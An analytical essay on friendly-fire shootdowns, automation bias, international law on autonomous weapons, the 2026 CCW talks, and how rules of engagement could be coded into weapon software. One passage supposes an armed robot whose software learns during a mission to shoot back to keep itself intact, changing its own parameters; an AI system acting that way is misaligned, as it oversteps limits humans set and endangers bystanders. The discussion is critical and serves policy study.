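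The new safeguard made an order to prepare work as an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Anyone who adds a safety step to an autonomous weapon should then recheck what every existing command does.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the US Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, a single fault misled all the operators, so their agreement was not strong confirmation that the jet was a missile.

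An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, which seems fair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Far more friends than enemies

Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles over 30 days in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for each missile (Defense Science Board, 2005). The batteries destroyed eight of the missiles and probably the ninth, so the board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success at missile defense.

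Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, which sounds very low. But the Patriots engaged only eleven targets in the whole war, so nearly one in five was friendly. (*Machine Failing* counts twelve engagements, apparently by including the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired.)

The same imbalance made a missing IFF reply weak evidence that a target was hostile. If the equipment failed on just one flight in a hundred, about 410 friendly flights would have given no reply, compared with nine real missiles. The actual failure rate is not public, but the Defense Science Board said that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

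### Which faults mattered most

The Tornado's IFF equipment had passed a check on the ground, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. The investigators suspected a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The crew could use the procedure for flying home without IFF only if they knew that theirs had failed.

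Patriot's settings deserve more blame than the broken equipment, because an air force flying 41,000 missions has to expect some failures, and the settings made this one fatal. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to its own base met them. The British board said that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. *Machine Failing* quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for such missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or included it in the crews' training.

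The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely. But the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled all the Tornado's IFF.

The F/A-18 was lost mainly because of the false track and the confusion over modes. Better IFF might have done little to protect its pilot, because ballistic missiles never reply to IFF and operators would not have found silence suspicious. Hawley blames the design of automatic mode, which gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

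### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and stop looking for evidence against it. It can make people act on a false alarm, or miss a danger because no alarm went off. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board concluded that if the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

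The term can make this sound more like a personal failing than it was. The crew did look for contrary evidence when they checked the IFF, and they had only a minute and few other sources to consult. *Machine Failing* argues that even more experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. Too much trust only partly explains the F/A-18 case. Commanders had introduced the standby arrangement because they had begun to doubt the software, and the arrangement failed because someone lost track of which mode the batteries were in.

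Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's account, people who watch a system that is nearly always right stop checking it and lose practice at doing the work themselves. They must then take over in the cases that the software handles worst. Hawley thinks it may be unreasonable to expect crews to supervise reliably under these conditions. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in practice this could mean little more than having somebody at the console.

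This makes it harder to accept the Defense Science Board's main remedy of giving operators more involvement and control. The crew that shot down the Tornado already had to decide whether to fire, but they had only a minute and, like the ground commander in Kunduz, little independent information.

### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved each engagement. Patriots shot down nothing else in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody learned whether approval would have arrived in time. Hawley thinks it often would not. In 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements.

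The British board's reviewer recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, better links between air-defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army added more oversight of firing decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question the system's classifications.

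Hawley provides the best evidence on whether the Army's changes worked, and it is discouraging. The Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in tests of upgraded software, particularly when events did not follow the script. *Machine Failing* traces the problem further back, to a software procurement process that collects users' feedback only when the design is nearly finished and too expensive to change.

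### The USS Gettysburg and later shootdowns

On the night of 21 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at Super Hornets returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One hit its target after the crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships with missiles and drones, and Navy investigators found that someone had misidentified a friendly jet as an anti-ship missile (Air Force Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025).

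The ship's IFF and its data link with the aircraft had been unreliable for weeks. Investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that both were working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre without knowing about the IFF fault. Observers aboard thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the returning jets appeared as "unknown". After a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us", the officer responsible for the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

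Unlike the Patriot crew, the cruiser's captain could consult a larger team and a carrier group. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators found the decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent. Still, the Navy's summary, reprinted in *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* (The War Zone), also cites too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the group. The cruiser's crew held the outdated assumptions themselves, whereas the Patriots' were mostly in their settings. A machine could have avoided part of this mistake by displaying a warning until someone fixed the faulty IFF.

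Two incidents from 2026 are less useful comparisons. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three jets in March to "Kuwaiti air defenses". But Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot them down. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 in December.

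### Who checks the stored assumptions

In 2003 no single organisation was responsible for checking the Patriots' settings against the conditions of the actual war. An air headquarters in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's batteries. The return routes for friendly aircraft did not properly account for the Patriots' locations. The people who knew how those aircraft would fly had apparently never discussed it with the people who knew what the software would classify as a missile.

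A crew with one minute to decide has no time to make that comparison, and contractors who write the software years earlier don't know which war it will be used in. A named officer should do the check, as suggested for Beirut, but at a headquarters where staff can see both the air traffic and the weapon's settings. This officer should approve the settings before an operation and after any change.

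A Patriot battery could lose permission to fire at suspected anti-radiation missiles, but not at ballistic missiles, when it lacks identification codes or a data link, just as an autonomous weapon could lose permission to fire when it lacks a no-strike list. This rule would have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. It would also leave the crew exposed to a real anti-radiation missile unless they switched off the radar, which would keep them from seeing ballistic missiles too.

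The officer could test the settings by running a day's friendly flights through the classification software, with the IFF replies removed, and counting how many it labels as missiles. The Tornado was flying at the published speeds and heights, so a replay of earlier flights would probably have shown that the software could mistake a normal approach to Ali Al Salem for a missile attack.

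## What law and policy require when circumstances change

Under Additional Protocol I, a treaty of international humanitarian law (IHL), soldiers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A US Army board applied a narrower duty of this kind in 2003, when it faulted an officer for not aborting a Patriot missile in flight. The protocol also protects people who surrender.

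### The duty to cancel or suspend

Soldiers have to do everything feasible to meet this duty. In the ICRC's summary, "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Instructions issued before an attack are not enough, because the duty continues during the attack.

Many changes in the rules of engagement (ROE) fall outside this duty. Suppose a commander forbids attacks on a bridge because the army wants to cross it next week. The bridge may still be a lawful target, so only the order protects it. A weapon programmed to follow only IHL could still attack it.

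It is also unclear to whom something must "become apparent" when nobody is watching. States have provisionally agreed in UN talks that IHL imposes obligations on states and people, not on machines. If a drone's camera records a white flag and no human sees the picture, one could argue that nothing has become apparent to anyone. On that reading, an army could escape the duty by cutting the radio link, which can't be what the drafters intended. So the duty has to affect the earlier decision whether to launch a weapon that nobody can call back.

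### An attack that begins at activation

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion by asking when an attack begins. An autonomous weapon may fly for an hour before it selects a target. The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not settle whether the attack starts at launch or when the weapon selects a target.

In the ICRC's view, each strike is a separate attack, but all of them start when a human activates the weapon. The law requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they must make that judgement before activation because no human chooses the target afterwards. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes during that time. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when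 an attack begins, but its view has a precedent in the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply when someone lays the mine rather than when someone steps on it.

How much a user must foresee depends on how large an area the weapon searches and for how long. Suppose a civilian truck resembling the target enters each square kilometre about once every ten hours. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for half an hour would encounter such a truck about once in twenty launches, and a commander could look over the area first. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for a day would encounter about 240 of them, most of which would arrive after the commander had looked.

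The ICRC wants strict limits on the area, duration and number of strikes. It would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, and only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC points out in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that a bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only during that use. Someone who activates a weapon against buses therefore cannot know whether a bus will be a lawful target when the weapon strikes. People can become protected within seconds, which adds to the ICRC's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people.

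Tanks are a safer target category than buses, but a sensor trained to recognize a tank's shape will still identify it as a tank when its crew is climbing out to surrender.

The ICRC also rejects autonomy as an excuse for being unable to intervene. If a feasible alternative weapon would let a human intervene and reduce civilian harm, the law may require using it instead. Where nobody can intervene, the ICRC wants a mechanism, with a backup, that destroys or disables the weapon, but it does not accept that such a mechanism alone fulfils the duty.

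An army facing heavy jamming can argue that using a weapon with a radio link was not feasible, because no such weapon would have reached the target. This argument seems fair on some parts of the front in Ukraine. But without a radio link, the limits on area and time matter more, because they are the only protection left if circumstances change after launch.

### Whether the law requires a human decision for each strike

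Several governments deny that the law requires continuous human control. They argued this in Geneva in 2026, at a meeting of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore objected to a proposal that humans remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate said the proposal seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds.

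Israel argued that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Canada said control could be direct or indirect, and could come before or during an attack.

The ICRC's delegate accepted part of this, saying that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC and Israel therefore agree that a human need not supervise every moment of an operation. Disagreement is sharper over limits on target types, area and duration. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon must have some version of all these limits, while Canada did not regard the proposed measures as existing or cumulative obligations.

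Singapore is right about air defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a human in charge but only a minute to decide. However, an incoming missile also remains a missile until impact, so its legal status has little time to change. By contrast, when a drone searches a city for hours, a human would often have time to intervene, and the people below have time to surrender, flee or take shelter in a building that was empty at launch.

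Moving human judgement to the planning stage also makes foresight more important. If the last human decision comes an hour before the strike, whoever makes it has to anticipate an hour of changes. A commander who accepts the opposing view therefore needs the limits on area and time even more.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target.

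The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing.

This rule works well for a drone that runs out of time or drifts off course, but less well when a ceasefire begins twenty minutes into a one-hour mission. The commander's intentions have changed, but the drone has only a record of the old ones. Because it is still inside its area and has forty minutes left, a clock and a position sensor would not cause it to stop.

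The directive also requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to follow the applicable ROE, but it mostly covers design, testing and approval. Brennan Deveraux, a US Army officer, has found a gap in policy on how units should use the weapons once they have them. A battalion that receives new ROE while its drones are in the air needs to know who recalls them, who loads the new limits and who checks the result.

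### Who may change a weapon's mission parameters

The UN expert group addressed this problem more directly. The December 2025 draft of its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) asked states to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during a mission. Mission parameters are the limits a human sets before activation, such as target types, area, duration and number of engagements.

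Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants disliked the word "significantly" when the group discussed the draft in January. Their worry is reasonable, because a weapon that enlarged its search area by 5 percent a day would double it in about two weeks, although no single increase would look significant.

According to another United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft on 3 September 2026 that used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. "Material" is also vague, but it may be an improvement if people read it as referring to a change's consequences. For example, moving a boundary by only 50 metres would be material if it brought a hospital inside the area.

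The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September. The report kept a requirement of "control and human judgment". Israel preferred this word order because "human judgment and control" might suggest continuous supervision.

Other parts were removed or narrowed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also narrows the scope from international law in general to IHL.

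Two of these cuts matter especially when ROE change. Without traceability, investigators may not be able to tell which parameters a weapon was using when it fired, or whether a human had set them. The narrower scope matters when a mission moves from combat to policing, because the limits on using force in policing come largely from human rights law.

The December draft had also included measures for states to limit the number of engagements and to restrict autonomous weapons to military objects. The second restriction had been removed by the summer, and the ICRC was still asking for both at the final session. The draft let states provide for stopping a weapon through either timely deactivation or a mechanism such as self-destruction. A drone with only a self-destruct timer would satisfy that measure and still keep attacking during the first part of a ceasefire.

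### Turkey's reading

The measure on mission parameters had become paragraph 36(d) by the last day. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from that same day, had described it as an assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate gave a more permissive reading, saying that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation".

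Few people would object to the part about navigation, since a drone has to steer round a hill, but self-protection is harder. Two armed robots could be patrolling a town under peacetime rules. An officer has told the first to hold fire unless someone shoots at it, and then to shoot back. The second has orders only to hold fire, but its software learns during the mission that shooting back keeps it intact. Their behaviour would look the same to a bystander. On Turkey's reading, the first robot is acceptable because a human wrote the condition in advance, while the second is unacceptable because it changed its own parameters.

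This distinction is sensible, since somebody considered the first robot's response beforehand and can answer for it. But if an officer may give a robot an instruction as broad as "adapt to the threat level", almost anything it does afterwards falls within parameters that a human authorised, and the measure no longer restricts much. To prevent this, the human should have to specify both the condition and the permission that follows from it.

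A weapon does not need this kind of permission to hold its fire when it detects a white flag, because mission parameters are limits, and doing less than they allow stays within them.

Turkey spoke only for itself, so its reading does not bind other governments. Its delegate added that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Even so, a state that later deploys a robot that defends itself can point out that Turkey announced this reading before joining the consensus.

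### What the Review Conference decided

The elements were supposed to inform the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, more than half of its membership, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

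Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, the proposal had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed from the text.

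The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not decide what it should contain or whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Løvold, who plainly wanted a treaty, concludes that governments serious about the issue will have to pursue it elsewhere.

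That may be too pessimistic, since the instrument could still become a protocol, but either country can block it. Russia had already said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. For now, experts from these governments have agreed on the measure on mission parameters, but no treaty obliges the governments to follow it. Existing IHL, including the duty to cancel or suspend, still binds them.

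### Tyres on tanks and the legal review of new software

Under IHL, states party to Additional Protocol I must also review each new weapon, long before anyone activates it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says they must repeat the review if a modification changes the weapon's function or effects, including when machine learning changes how the weapon selects targets. The December draft of the UN text called for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

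A workshop at West Point used the example of tyres on tanks to show how legal review can delay software updates. Software that recognises a tank by its outline may fail once the crew has covered the turret with tyres. Engineers could retrain it on new pictures within days, but the new version selects targets differently, so it may need a new legal review. The enemy may have switched to netting before that review is finished. If a review took a month and the disguise changed every week, the approved software would always be about four disguises out of date.

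The review matters because retraining can create new mistakes. For example, farmers weigh down the plastic sheets over their silage with old tyres, so software that has learned to associate tyres with tanks might start attacking farms. A test that used only pictures of tanks would not reveal this mistake.

The harm from delay also depends on how the old software fails. If it merely misses disguised tanks, the army can lawfully keep using it during the review, though its own soldiers may be killed by tanks the weapon missed. If a change on the battlefield makes the software hit the wrong targets, for example because civilians have begun driving abandoned army trucks, the army should suspend the weapon at once, which requires no legal review.

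Lawyers could shorten the wait by approving a range of updates in advance. In the first review, they might allow retraining against new disguises as long as the target is still a tank, the area limits stay the same, and the new version makes no more errors than the old one on a large set of civilian objects. An update outside that range would need a full review. The weak point is that the set of civilian objects goes out of date. Someone other than the engineers who retrain the software should keep adding to it, preferably someone who has seen the farms where the system operates.

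### Whether new rules of engagement count as a modification

Changing the ROE loaded in a weapon can alter what it attacks without changing its recognition software. By the ICRC's test, this could count as a modification because the weapon's effects change. But a Patriot battery should not need a new weapons review every time it goes from "weapons free" to "weapons tight", because both settings were part of the system from the start and a competent review would have covered them.

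The better test is whether the new rules require the weapon to do something that reviewers have not already examined. A shorter time limit or a smaller area would rarely need another review. Permission to attack trucks as well as tanks would need one if the original review covered only tanks. A new definition of hostile intent would also need one, because the software would have to recognise behaviour it had not been tested on. The headquarters that issues the new definition may regard it as a routine change to the ROE, even though engineers would treat it as new targeting software.

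Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction in the Pentagon's approval process. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. A move from combat to crowd control would surely count as a different mission, but a tighter limit within the same mission would not.

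Tighter rules need a technical test even when they need no legal review. For example, a lawyer would have found nothing wrong with the 2003 order that put Patriot launchers on standby.

For any of this to work, the lawyers who review weapons would have to cooperate with legal advisers in the field. The reviewers work during development and cannot know which ROE will apply. The field advisers check the ROE but may never have seen the weapon's test results. The reviewers could give each weapon a list of the permissions they examined, in terms that a field adviser can compare with a new order. If the order includes a permission that is not on the list, the adviser should refuse to let the order be loaded into the weapon until the reviewers have examined it.

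## Writing rules of engagement into software

Before loading new rules of engagement (ROE) into an autonomous weapon, someone has to translate them into conditions that a computer can evaluate. The best-known design for this is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding. Arkin named it after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe limits.

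### How the ethical governor works

The governor sits between the software that plans a weapon's actions and the hardware that carries them out. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) calls it a "bolt-on component". The governor stores each rule as a record that shows whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active, and the logical condition that expresses it. The condition for one sample prohibition is true when the software has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the ROE, whereas obligations come only from the ROE.

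Each time the planner proposes a lethal action, the governor takes these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone", meaning the area where commanders have authorised attacks.
2. It checks that the identification of the target is certain enough.
3. It tests every active prohibition. If even one is true, it blocks the shot and reports the reason.
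4. It tests the obligations. If none is true, it blocks the shot.
5. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm would still be out of proportion, it blocks the shot.

The word "obligation" is unusual here, because ROE mostly specify when soldiers may shoot, not when they must. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a machine should need a positive reason to fire as well as permission. One benefit is that the weapon holds its fire in any situation the rules do not cover. The drawback is a loss of discretion. In Somalia, Canadian company commanders agreed among themselves not to shoot at children, but a governor applies such a prohibition only if somebody writes it down.

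The logic also depends entirely on the statements it receives. Arkin and colleagues assume that machines can identify targets accurately, and acknowledge that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected that better sensors and faster processing would eventually let machines identify targets better than people. But a governor would still approve an attack on a hospital if its input labeled the hospital an intelligence headquarters.

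### Overriding the governor

Arkin's team added a "responsibility advisor" so that people could not later deny having authorised the weapon's actions. Before a mission, the operator reads each obligation and ticks a box to accept it, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since their last training, and types a name to take final responsibility.

During the mission, an operator can stop a shot alone and without explanation. Allowing a shot that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The system shows them the rules they are about to break and sends a record to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out this second override.

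Their logic for combining the two overrides can fail when ROE change, because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator overrides a permission to fire at a truck, and a ceasefire order then reaches the weapon. The governor's decision changes to "do not fire", but the operator's override is still on and reverses that too, so the weapon can fire. The requirement for two people should prevent this, but only if the software reapplies it every time the governor's decision changes. A separate stop command that always takes precedence would be simpler.

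Accepting obligations before launch also fails to cover any added during flight. Removing an obligation creates no new use of force that someone must answer for. The software could therefore apply tighter rules at once, but wait for an authorised person to accept looser ones.

### A funeral under two sets of rules

One of the team's test scenarios re-enacts a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside its kill zone. Their identification is certain, and the drone is obliged to attack targets of their type. But the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so a prohibition applies and the governor blocks the shot.

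Now suppose the funeral ends and the armed men walk out of the gate. Under the combat rules, the prohibition no longer applies and the drone may fire. If the commander has replaced those rules with stabilization rules in the meantime, the check runs differently:

| Step | Combat rules | Stabilization rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to establish | Are these enemy fighters, and are they in the kill zone? | Is anyone committing a hostile act or showing hostile intent? |
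| Prohibitions | No attacks near cultural landmarks | The same, and no attack without a warning if time allows |
| Obligations | Attack groups of enemy fighters | Defend soldiers and the people whom the ROE specify |
| Civilian harm | Keep it low and in proportion to the target's importance | Perhaps allow none |
| Result outside the gate | Fire | Hold fire |

The order of the steps stays the same, and an engineer could make the swap by changing the list of active rules. The first row changes most. The combat rules are mainly status-based, so the software has to recognise a kind of target, while the stabilization rules require it to interpret conduct, a task it may never have been tested on.

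To apply the rule about warnings, the software must also keep a record of whether anyone warned the men and whether they had time to respond. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos (2026) works on a related problem for AI agents that assist military staff. He proposes checks on where something is, what has already happened and what a message means.

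Even the cemetery rule leaves a programmer to decide what distance counts as "near". If the limit is 100 metres, the drone spares a man standing 80 metres from the wall, but if it is 50 metres, the drone may kill him. Commanders should choose that number themselves, because it determines who may be attacked as much as the written rule does.

### Versions and priorities

To handle changes, each rule needs a version number, the name of the authority that issued it, start and end times, and a reference to any rule it replaces. The times need a time zone. If a ceasefire starts at 18:00 in a country three hours ahead of UTC, and the software treats that time as UTC, the weapon will keep attacking for three hours after the ceasefire begins.

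Replacing the whole set of rules at once is safer than editing it piece by piece, because a half-finished edit could combine a new permission with an old definition of "hostile". The weapon should use the version in force when it fires, even if it took off under an earlier one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI agents in general, in which software evaluates clauses against the law in force at the time of each act. It would treat a military mission plan as one such set of clauses.

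A list from the 1992 Los Angeles riots shows how many missions one change in status can rule out. The California National Guard served first under the state governor and then under federal command. Near the end, the Guard set up a group of soldiers and police that listed 15 appropriate types of mission. *Lessons in Command and Control from the Los Angeles Riots* (Schnaubelt, 1997) reprints the list. All 15 were appropriate under state command, or under federal command with a mission to "restore" law and order. If the federal mission was only to "preserve" law and order, 11 of them were no longer appropriate, including crowd dispersal and traffic control. Software could easily look up every entry except the last, "Other missions mutually agreed upon", which only people can fill in.

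Conflicts between rules are harder to handle. Lawyers often prefer the later rule to the earlier one, the specific rule to the general one, and the order of a higher authority to that of a lower one. These preferences can conflict. If a new general order allows attacks on drones and an older, more specific one forbids firing over a refugee camp, the newer order permits shooting at a drone above the camp, but the older one prohibits it.

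Labelling rules by importance does not resolve every conflict between them. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes ten ROE for an AI system at a military checkpoint and marks six "critical" and four "high". These labels do not determine which rule takes priority when two critical rules conflict.

### A ceasefire, an ambush and a hospital

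Defeasible logic is a way of writing rules so that a stronger rule overrides a weaker one when both apply and lead to opposite conclusions. If neither rule is stronger, the software draws no conclusion, and a weapon should then hold its fire.

Suppose an autonomous weapon protects a patrol and has four rules:

- **Combat:** fire at identified members of the militia.
- **Ceasefire:** from 18:00, do not fire at the militia.
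- **Defence:** fire at anyone who is attacking the patrol.
- **Hospital:** do not fire at anyone in or on a hospital.

The drafters specify that the ceasefire rule overrides the combat rule, the defence rule overrides the ceasefire rule, and the hospital rule overrides the defence rule. At 18:20 a militia member appears with a rifle.

| What he does | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walks past the patrol | Combat, ceasefire | Hold fire, because ceasefire beats combat |
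| Shoots at the patrol from the street | Combat, ceasefire, defence | Fire, because defence beats ceasefire |
| Shoots at the patrol from a hospital roof | All four | Hold fire, because hospital beats defence and ceasefire beats combat |

If someone loaded the ceasefire into Arkin's governor as a plain prohibition, the weapon could not defend the patrol in the street case, because the governor blocks a shot whenever any prohibition applies. The drafters could add "unless he is attacking" to the ceasefire rule, but they would need similar exceptions in other rules and might forget one.

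The hospital rule in this example is stricter than the law. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack and ignore a warning to stop. A weapon is poorly suited to judge whether that has happened and whether the harm to patients would be excessive, so a human should have to activate the exception. Meanwhile, the patrol may have to take cover, or shoot back itself if its own rules allow it.

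The four rules also fail to specify whether the hospital rule overrides the combat rule, a mistake that stays hidden until the ceasefire ends. If the software holds fire when rules conflict, the omission is harmless. But if it follows the newest rule, and headquarters reissues the combat rule when fighting resumes, the weapon could attack fighters in the hospital. Prohibitions that come from the law of war should therefore be strict, so that no version of the ROE can override them.

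Defeasible rules lack a useful property of Arkin's governor, in which adding a prohibition can never allow a shot that the old rules would have blocked. Because defeasible rules can override one another, a new rule can restore permissions elsewhere in the set, so engineers have to repeat all the tests after every change.

### Coding "hostile intent"

Software can identify a hospital by its coordinates, but hostile intent is harder to encode. The checkpoint rules mentioned above forbid lethal force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". Sensors record only conduct, so a programmer has to decide which conduct confirms hostile intent.

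An obvious attempt is "points a rifle at a soldier for at least one second". This would flag a nervous guard looking through his rifle scope to see who is coming, and would miss the truck driver in Beirut. Adding "or drives towards a guarded position without slowing down" would flag the truck driver but also, on the American account of the Calipari shooting, the Italians' car. The programmer can keep adjusting the numbers, but each adjustment trades missed attacks against mistaken killings.

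A better approach is to split the term into three parts. Firing at soldiers always counts as hostile, carrying a rifle never counts on its own, and a human decides everything in between. The checkpoint rules do part of this by requiring the system to fall back on "defensive monitoring" when intent is ambiguous. But in a stabilization mission, most of the difficult cases would fall in between, so the weapon would constantly defer to a human and save its operators little work.

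### "Cover me" in Los Angeles

A word can also cause trouble when everyone who uses it is sure what it means. During the 1992 riots, police officers and US Marines went to a house where a couple were fighting. Someone inside fired two rounds of birdshot through the door and hit the officers. One officer shouted "cover me!" to the Marines.

When the officer asked for cover, he wanted the Marines to point their weapons and be ready to respond. Marines were trained to provide cover by shooting, so they fired more than 200 rounds into the house. Nobody inside was hurt, although the police later found that the couple's children were at home, according to the Guard general James Delk, whom Schnaubelt quotes.

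The Marines might have fired even without the misunderstanding, because someone had just shot the officers. But an attack by one person hardly explains firing 200 rounds into a house whose occupants they could not see.

Formal code would not necessarily have helped. If police and military systems each had a precise but different definition of the command "cover", both would work until they exchanged messages. Coalition allies who share data could have the same problem with "hostile". Two systems can use the same label for different things, so engineers should run the same test cases on both before connecting them.

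The troops in Los Angeles also had a rule that could almost have been coded as written. An attachment to their ROE set out six levels of readiness, defined by the positions of the rifle, bayonet, magazine and first round. The joint commander ordered the lowest level, with the magazine in its pouch, unless there was a specific threat. Most of the deployed National Guard soldiers kept a magazine in the rifle anyway, because their officers feared that a soldier might die while trying to load. Software would have followed the order exactly, whether or not the officers were right about the danger.

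### Rules of engagement for weapons

Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, argued in a 2021 chapter that traditional ROE can work for autonomous weapons but may eventually need some adapting, from rules aimed at the operator to rules written for a specific weapon.

This seems right, partly because ordinary ROE leave out important requirements. Boddens Hosang notes that they do not normally mention necessity and proportionality, because drafters understand both to apply to every use of force. A programmer who coded only the written rules would omit both, as some versions of the Canadian soldiers' card did in Somalia.

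In *Rules of Engagement as a Security Protocol*, Marcinko asks whether autonomous weapons would need ROE separate from those of the human force around them. Complete separation would be risky because a headquarters could announce a ceasefire to its soldiers and forget to issue the weapons' version, or the two sets of rules could come to differ, as the Blue Card and the White Card did in Beirut. It would be safer to issue one order with an annex for each type of weapon, and to make the order invalid until every annex is ready. But waiting for the annexes could delay an urgent ceasefire, so a plain order to stop firing should not need any.

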